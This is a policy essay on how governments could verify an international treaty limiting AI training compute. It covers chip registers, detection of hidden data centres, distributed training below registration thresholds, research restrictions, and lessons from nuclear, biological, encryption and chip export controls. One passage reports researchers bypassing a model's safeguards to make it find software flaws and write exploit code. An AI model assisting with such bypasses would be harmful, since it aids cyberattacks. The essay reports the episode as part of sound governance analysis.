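AI chips are easiest to count at the factories that make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. Inspectors could follow each chip from there through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Under MIRI's draft treaty, any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

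This method misses chips that smugglers divert on the way. It also depends on China opening its chip factories to foreigners. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now, since Koopmanschap and Barten think that in the next few years nobody could hide a factory complex enough to make frontier chips.

Factory inspections don't cover chips already sold, so governments would also need a register of those. Sales records would be a good start. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of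 the total. That catalogue uses public sources, so intelligence agencies can probably do better.

Owners could also make false reports to the register. For example, an owner could report chips as broken and move them somewhere else. MIRI's draft addresses this by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. But such rules don't help if a government falsifies its own country's register.

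### Heat and power

A large data centre is hard to disguise because it gives off so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. In a small test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

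Electricity records also become less useful as projects get smaller. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, while most offices use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady 10-megawatt load isn't enough to identify an AI project. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as 100 chips. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the company's records.

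These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme attempt at concealment, a training run on 100,000 H100s at the bottom of the sea. The run would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which an undersea cable could easily carry, and seawater would cool the chips. Repairs would be much harder, because technicians can't enter a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. Only a rich state could afford enough spare equipment to work around the failures.

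Satellites probably wouldn't detect the heat from an underwater data center except in shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones would do only slightly better. Construction would be easier to spot, because it would involve shipyards that can build large pressure vessels and ships that can lay suitable power cables, of which there are perhaps 20 to 30 worldwide. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide its chips underground or in a building disguised as a factory. This is only partly reassuring, because an underground site has the same advantages and is easier to repair. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

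### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, check their serial numbers and install tamper-proof cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. If the treaty allows challenge inspections, inspectors can demand to see a suspected site at short notice. But they need a reason to suspect the site, and a government with nothing to hide may still refuse to let foreigners into a military base.

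Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did. Linking the chips with slow cables would therefore let a company serve its customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, or they could ask the operator to declare every job and then rerun some themselves to check that the results match. If they reran a random 1 per cent of jobs, an operator that had falsely declared 300 jobs would have about a 5 per cent chance of going undetected. Reruns would not reveal work on chips the inspectors did not know about.

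A harmless use of a finished model is hard to tell from a dangerous one, because the same model might write software for a bank or look for a better way to train its successor. Companies already scan their customers' requests for attempts to make biological weapons, but nobody knows whether similar scanning would catch a government trying to disguise its AI research. As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. This would be reliable, but the owner would lose everything the chips could have produced.

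Chips that monitor themselves would make inspections less intrusive. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that versions able to resist a competent government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure ones might be ready within months. Adding the secure monitoring to existing chips could take another one to two years, for a total of three to seven. A treaty signed before that work is finished would need inspectors on site.

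### Spies and whistleblowers

A project's spending and staff may reveal a site that satellites can't find. A secret project has to buy equipment, pay staff and recruit specialists, whose former colleagues may wonder where they went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that methods for tracing such spending could be ready in less than a year. Governments could also offer whistleblowers rewards, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

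These methods can work on projects of any size, but they are less reliable against a small, loyal team or a state that severely punishes disclosure. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may be reluctant to show its evidence, because doing so could get the spy killed. And if AI takes over more of the work, a secret project will employ fewer people who might talk.

### Why the register must reach small clusters

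MIRI's draft lets an owner keep up to 16 H100s, or chips with equivalent computing power and memory, without registering them. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the training run achieves 40 per cent of that, in a year they perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

The cluster would take 18 days to pass 10²² FLOP, above which the draft requires approval. After about six months it would pass 10²³ FLOP, the limit on further training of older models. It would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the main limit on new models. MIRI estimates that reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years, because it assumes that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and achieve 50 per cent of their top speed.

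Larger clusters reach the main limit much sooner:

| H100s in the cluster | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 5 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |

If the register began at 1,000 chips, an owner with slightly fewer could break the main limit in about a month without having to register. Satellites wouldn't reliably detect such an owner, because they become reliable only at about 10,000 chips, a hundred times the number needed to break the limit within a year.

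Even a register that begins just above 16 chips has a weakness, which is that someone could link many small clusters over the internet. If linking them cost nothing, five clusters would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, 50 would reach 10²⁵ and 500 would reach 10²⁶. In practice, slow connections waste much of the work. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled these losses for clusters that each had no more computing power than 16 H100s. He allowed up to two years for training and, in these cases, faster arithmetic:

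| Training compute | Clusters needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The largest figures are very uncertain because Rahman had to extrapolate from experiments with far fewer clusters, and the biggest published training run of this kind used only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Small clusters also can't hold a very large model, so he estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model no better than one from an ordinary run with about a fifth of the compute. But the first row requires little extrapolation, and it shows that two unregistered clusters could break the treaty's main limit.

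Linking the clusters would be illegal, because under MIRI's draft, chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, but the link would be hard to detect. Rahman doubts that inspectors could recognise the internet traffic, since the clusters could run on less bandwidth than an ordinary American household has. He places more hope in tracking individual chips, limiting the memory of unregistered clusters and rewarding whistleblowers. The draft already includes a memory limit, which would rule out some of his cheaper arrangements but not the pair of clusters in the first row. It does not require owners to register every loose chip, and adding that requirement seems worthwhile.

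### Watching research

MIRI's draft also restricts some AI research, so that better methods don't undermine its training limits. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that everyone was obeying such restrictions.

Research is harder to watch than chips because much of it needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. That work would fit easily in a cluster the treaty leaves unregistered. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want many more chips to test its ideas. It would also need people with rare skills.

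Scher lists 28 measures. Some are for finding secret projects. They include whistleblower programmes, spying, interviews, searches under an international warrant, and sting operations in which an agent pretends to recruit for an illegal project. Others apply to known AI companies, which might have to accept resident auditors, register their research plans in advance and let an AI check their code for forbidden methods. At monitored data centres, inspectors could review training runs for new techniques, so a secret team could not easily use those large clusters to scale up its discoveries. The remaining measures would stop people from building or spreading AIs that can do the research themselves.

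The least intrusive measures are also among the easiest to start. A whistleblower programme hardly affects anyone who obeys the rules, and several employees could regularly sign statements that their company is doing no forbidden research. The most intrusive measures might require researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that record what they do. Scher also considers lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. A government could use many of these powers against political opponents or legitimate science, especially where courts can't restrain the government.

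Scher is uncertain how easy the restrictions would be to verify. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence services the best way to find secret projects, and automated checks the best way to monitor known companies, though many of these checks still need a lot of development. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, because a team could use one both for experiments and for running AIs that do research. Research restrictions therefore depend heavily on finding hidden chips. If AI can do the research without people, the number of human experts will no longer limit what a secret data centre can achieve.

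The restrictions could gain useful time even if some people broke them. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Rahman assumes in his model that algorithms under such a treaty would become 1.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take about 11 years to fall a hundredfold, compared with about four years if efficiency tripled each year. Neither Scher's guess nor Rahman's assumption is based on experience with such a ban.

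### Ways of escape

A government that expects a treaty could hide chips before the register begins. It could buy extra chips through front companies or leave the chips in its military data centres off the register. Perhaps a million chips have no known owner, and 1 per cent of them would be enough for a 10,000-chip cluster. A powerful state could probably hide several thousand chips, and perhaps tens of thousands. Without its government's help, a company might hide only a few hundred, because the police could search its buildings and question its staff. A small group with money could keep 16 chips legally and might hide a few dozen more.

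All three could afford to spread a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest forbidden level, over many sites, since the hardware costs less than many houses in San Francisco. But DeepSeek-V3 used more compute than that in 2024, so a small group that trained at this level with today's methods would get a worse model than ones it could download for free. To train at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would need thousands of sites, and the discovery of any one could expose the project. If each of 4,706 sites independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors would find at least one would be above 99 per cent. Only a state or one of the richest companies could afford to try, and a state could use fewer, larger sites that it protected from inspection.

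Someone could also divide a training run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a harmless part. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring and warns that it will be hard to detect unless the companies share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to splitting up bank deposits to avoid rules against money laundering. Compute structuring is a serious problem for a law that relies on each cloud company to report large customers. It would be less serious under MIRI's draft, because inspectors would monitor all the large clusters and could compare what they found.

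The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller makes a broader objection, which the same 2026 paper describes as the strongest sceptical position. He argues that AI is one more use of networked computers, so governments could regulate it only by controlling all of them, which he considers unrealistic at best. His view is too pessimistic about frontier training today, which uses huge numbers of specialised chips from a few factories. His argument would be much stronger if ordinary computers could do the same work.

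Methods that need less compute could make a hidden project harder to detect. If the compute required fell threefold a year, then about 18 months from now one unregistered 16-chip cluster running for a year could train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. At the slower rate in Rahman's model, reaching that point would take four years. A state could pursue such methods in a secret laboratory, and a company could do some of the work under cover of permitted research. A small group is less likely to make the discoveries itself, but it could use any that leaked. Inspectors might have no warning of an entirely new approach to AI.

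Algorithmic progress is probably the most dangerous way for a hidden project to escape detection in the long run, while hidden chips are the most urgent problem at the start. Governments can dismantle a secret cluster once they find it, but they can't make people forget an efficient training method. *The Closing Window* classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### How long inspectors would have

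Inspectors need to find a forbidden project before it finishes training. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, and a state that claimed to have deleted it could not prove that no copies remained. If construction takes B months, training takes T and governments need R months to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors must discover the project within

B + T − R months of the start of construction

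Suppose a state secretly builds a site with 100,000 H100s to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest known runs. Training would take about a month, on the same assumptions as before. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. If governments needed two months to respond, inspectors would have three months from the start of construction to find the site, and less if governments argued over the evidence. They would have about ten months to find a gigawatt site, which takes at least 12 months to build on current plans.

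MIRI's 90-day interval between updates to the register would use up nearly all of that time, so the updates would mainly help inspectors check declared sites. Inspectors would have to search for hidden sites continuously. The first weeks of a treaty would be especially dangerous because the state might already have finished its secret site. Only the month of training would then remain, and a government that needed two months to respond would be too late even if it learned of the site on the first day.

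The draft gives countries 120 days to declare and collect their chips, about as long as the fastest construction took. Scher and colleagues suggest a quicker alternative in which countries declare and centralise clusters of more than 100,000 H100s within ten days, and those of more than 10,000 within the following 30. They admit this might give states more opportunities to hide smaller clusters. The quicker schedule still seems better, since the largest sites leave the least time to respond.

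A project that used many small clusters could avoid months of construction, but its training would take longer. According to Rahman, a training run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense today, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Under a treaty that slowed progress, a two-year run could be worthwhile. That would give inspectors much more time to find the project, though it would also be much harder to see.

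Governments could gain more time by destroying existing AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that then decided to cheat might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Their treaty keeps the chips so that people can go on using present AI, and it therefore depends on inspectors finding some projects within a few months.

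## How well controls have held, from nuclear weapons to AI models

Finding a forbidden project in time helps only if someone stops it. Governments have never had to stop a superintelligence, but they have spent decades trying to control nuclear weapons, biological weapons and encryption. Since 2022 the United States has also tried to keep its best AI chips from China.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded. There were then four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. More than 60 years later there are nine, because China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have also built the bomb. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

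The difference between the 20 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and today's nine probably overstates what controls achieved. He wanted support for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to exaggerate, and some of the countries that worried him might never have built a bomb even without controls. But Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all worked towards one and then stopped.

Physics made the spread of nuclear weapons easier to control, because a bomb needs material that only specialised plants can make. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Better centrifuges have made enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide, but the amount of material a bomb needs doesn't fall every year, as it did in the world Toner imagined.

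The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the treaty together during the Cold War, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

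Nearly every country has accepted this unequal bargain, but India called it discriminatory and never signed. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Under a licensing system for superintelligence, excluded countries could object as India did, and the technology that licence holders shared to win them over might help them build superintelligence themselves.

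Some countries gave up trying to build nuclear weapons because they risked losing American protection. In 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plutonium-extraction plant after the United States put its support for the country in doubt. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor. A similar guarantee against a hostile superintelligence would be believable only if the protector had a comparable AI, so it fits better with licensing superintelligence than with banning it.

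North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, then suspended it with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming its withdrawal, with only that one day of notice left to run, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

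The inspectors had found the problem 14 years before North Korea's nuclear test, which is far more warning than we could expect from a secret AI project. Other governments still didn't stop North Korea, partly because its artillery could devastate Seoul and China feared that the country would collapse. Sanctions made North Korea poorer but didn't disarm it. In May 2026, according to Commersant, the United States and China were still confirming a "shared goal" of a North Korea without nuclear weapons.

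Force has had mixed results too. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran then went far beyond the limits. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran responded by restricting inspections, so inspectors could no longer account for uranium they had previously measured.

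According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far. The attacks may have delayed a bomb, but they also made it harder to know how close Iran was to one. The same could happen after an attack on a data centre, especially if the owner had kept a copy of the model's weights elsewhere. A government that had watched the United States abandon the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran would also have reason to doubt that it would receive any benefits promised for giving up superintelligence.

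The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, even though the chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired in February, and France had announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal. The treaty still binds its members despite the failed conference, and none has left since North Korea. But countries without the bomb have reason to complain that the nuclear powers are not keeping their promise to pursue disarmament.

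### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible.

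Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. In 1994, 19 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most victims of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on a single day.

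Secrecy also misled the people who were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, said that until he visited former American weapons sites in 1991, he had believed the United States had a secret programme too. Inspections might so have weakened the case for continuing the Soviet programme. Governments later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets, objections that AI companies could also make.

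Most countries seem to have obeyed the Biological Weapons Convention, perhaps because biological weapons are hard to aim and many armies didn't want them. A superintelligence would be much more tempting, so the Soviet Union's violation of the convention is strong evidence against relying on promises alone. It also supports protecting whistleblowers, since a defector told the West about Biopreparat, the secret Soviet program. But by then Biopreparat had been operating for about 15 years, and a secret AI project might need far less time.

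### Encryption

For much of the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so someone trying every 40-bit key would have to test at most

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

A 40-bit key was once enough to stop most people. But in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, broke another in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

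Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work but hardly slows the user, so a cheap home computer could run encryption that no government could break by trying every key. Cheap computing made the products permitted for export useless and let anyone who could copy a file get the forbidden ones. Supporters of Philip Zimmermann, the programmer the government had investigated, printed his program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. By 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The American government dropped most of its restrictions in 2000.

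The controls did damage that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites use the weak encryption that had been added in the 1990s to comply with the controls, because programmers had never removed it.

Limits on exporting fast computers also became outdated. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 with pictures of tanks, because an ordinary desktop machine had become fast enough to fall under export controls. The government soon raised the limit. By contrast, governments have to keep lowering a limit on training compute.

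Model weights resemble encryption software, since anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. AI chips are more like centrifuges, because very few factories can make them. Controls on weights could collapse, as controls on encryption did, once cheap computers can run dangerous models. Controls on chips may last longer, but only while dangerous models need many advanced chips.

### AI chips and China

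The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be enough for six secret sites of 100,000 H100s each.

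Epoch AI estimated this in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press reports, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave a median of about 700,000.

Both figures depend on guesses, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. For example, the assumption that investigators notice about a quarter of smuggling is based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the estimates aren't fully independent. Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and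 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China got about 1.2 million H100s' worth of computing power legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would then make up

0.66 / (0.66 + 1.2) ≈ 35 per cent

of its total, with a range from about 19 to 57 per cent. They would also have raised that total by 55 per cent. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a follower keeping pace with the leader, the extra chips would shorten China's lag by

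log(1.55) / log(24) ≈ 0.14 years

or less than two months. Even smuggling on this scale therefore wouldn't have cancelled most of the controls' effect. The model is crude, though, and one company with most of the smuggled chips would gain much more than the average.

The US government has also changed which chips it allows Nvidia to sell to China. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed sales again. China then discouraged its companies from buying the chip. That December Trump approved sales of the much faster H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* explains that supporters hoped to keep Chinese developers on American hardware and take sales from Huawei, China's main chip designer.

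In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumed refusal of licences to export H200 chips to China with case-by-case review. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The cap keeps the United States ahead in volume, but the policy also lets China legally buy chips that smugglers had been selling there at a premium.

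The US government has been slow to act on suspected breaches. Since 2024 it has investigated whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted chips to China. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, as part of the first additions to that list in more than a year, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

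Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four other agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months. The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls* quotes him as saying, "We have all the authorities that we need." If he is right, the obstacle was inside the government. A former official, Chris McGuire, has since argued that the blacklisting hardly restricts chips made in Taiwan, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already restricts the most advanced ones worldwide.

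Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI's estimate leaves out. The US government issued a rule restricting this on 16 November 2026. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that exporters need a licence if a foreign data centre will give companies from China and some other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A customer with 750 H100s could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the main limit in MIRI's treaty, in about 39 days.

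A treaty might work better than these controls, because China has no reason to help enforce rules designed to hold it back. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal there. If China had agreed to limits that also bound the United States, Chinese police could pursue the dealers. But the Megaspeed case suggests that a government may hesitate to punish a breach even when its security is at stake and its own agencies want to act.

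### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the United States applied export controls to two finished models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

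The order covered foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models, including the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and produce the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, foreigners barred from Fable 5 by the order could still get the ability that had caused the alarm from other models.

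In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but called for a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The government had given Anthropic no detailed explanation with the order. On 26 June it let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, including giving officials earlier access to powerful models and telling them about serious ways around its safeguards. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it interrupted harmless programming work more often.

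The episode showed that a government can withdraw a model worldwide within hours if the model runs only on servers belonging to its developer or the developer's partners. Separating users by nationality is much harder, because an internet address gives at best a rough location and a bank card doesn't show its owner's nationality. Even if compulsory identity checks were 99 per cent accurate, a service with 100 million foreign users would let a million of them through.

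Many people also reach a model through other software. A bank's program might send it requests from staff in ten countries, or an automated agent might call it without anyone typing a question. The bank would have to check every user's nationality and make sure no program passed a foreign employee's request to the model. Such checks are possible for a few carefully vetted organisations, which is how access to Mythos 5 began to return, but hardly for the general public.

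Nationality is also a poor guide to danger, since Americans can sell secrets too and a foreign researcher may be best able to find a fault. If a government applied the same rule to a superintelligence that never left its developer's building, it would mainly exclude the company's foreign staff. This might stop some spies, but the project would also lose people who could notice mistakes or report a coup.

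### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The AI dialogue and incident channel resulted from Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of incident the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. China added in its account of the meeting that AI must remain under human control. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

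Trump ruled out a slowdown the same weekend, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Public tests suggest a shorter lead, but his belief about the lead matters more here than its actual size, because he gave the lead as his reason for not opening up American AI to China.

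The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could be a first step towards agreed safety standards, but neither country promised to hold back a model that failed a test.

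After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Without a text, each government can decide for itself what counts as a major operation or as human involvement.

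These promises were fairly easy to make. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, and few leaders want a machine that can start a war without them. None of the agreements between September and November limits what either country may build, how much compute it may use or how quickly it may proceed, so both governments could keep every promise and still race to superintelligence.

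### Five conditions

Nuclear controls have lasted longest, helped by scarce materials, visible facilities, a fear shared by rivals, rewards for countries that abstained, and at least some willingness to punish those that didn't. Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though nearly all of them were in place, and most countries seem to have given up biological weapons with hardly any of these conditions present.

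AI does not fully meet any of the five conditions. The first two will probably weaken as training becomes cheaper, whatever governments do. The other three depend more on politics. Governments could offer protection and dependable access to AI to countries that abstain, and agree on penalties before anyone cheats. Shared fear is harder to create while each rival may still want an obedient superintelligence for itself.

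| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Encryption | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Yes: enriched uranium and plutonium | No | No | Partly: advanced chips are scarce, but a given capability needs fewer each year |
| Visibility | Mostly: large plants, with some secret sites | No | No | Partly: large data centres are visible, small clusters and research are not |
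| Shared fear | Yes: both superpowers feared more nuclear states | Partly | No | Partly: rivals fear loss of control, but may each want an obedient superintelligence |
| Benefits for those who abstain | Yes: civilian technology, and protection for allies | Few | No | Not yet: there are only proposals |
| Willingness to punish | Uneven: strong pressure on Taiwan, too little on North Korea | Very little | Some, until the government gave up | Weak: years passed before the Megaspeed listing, and no agreement has penalties |
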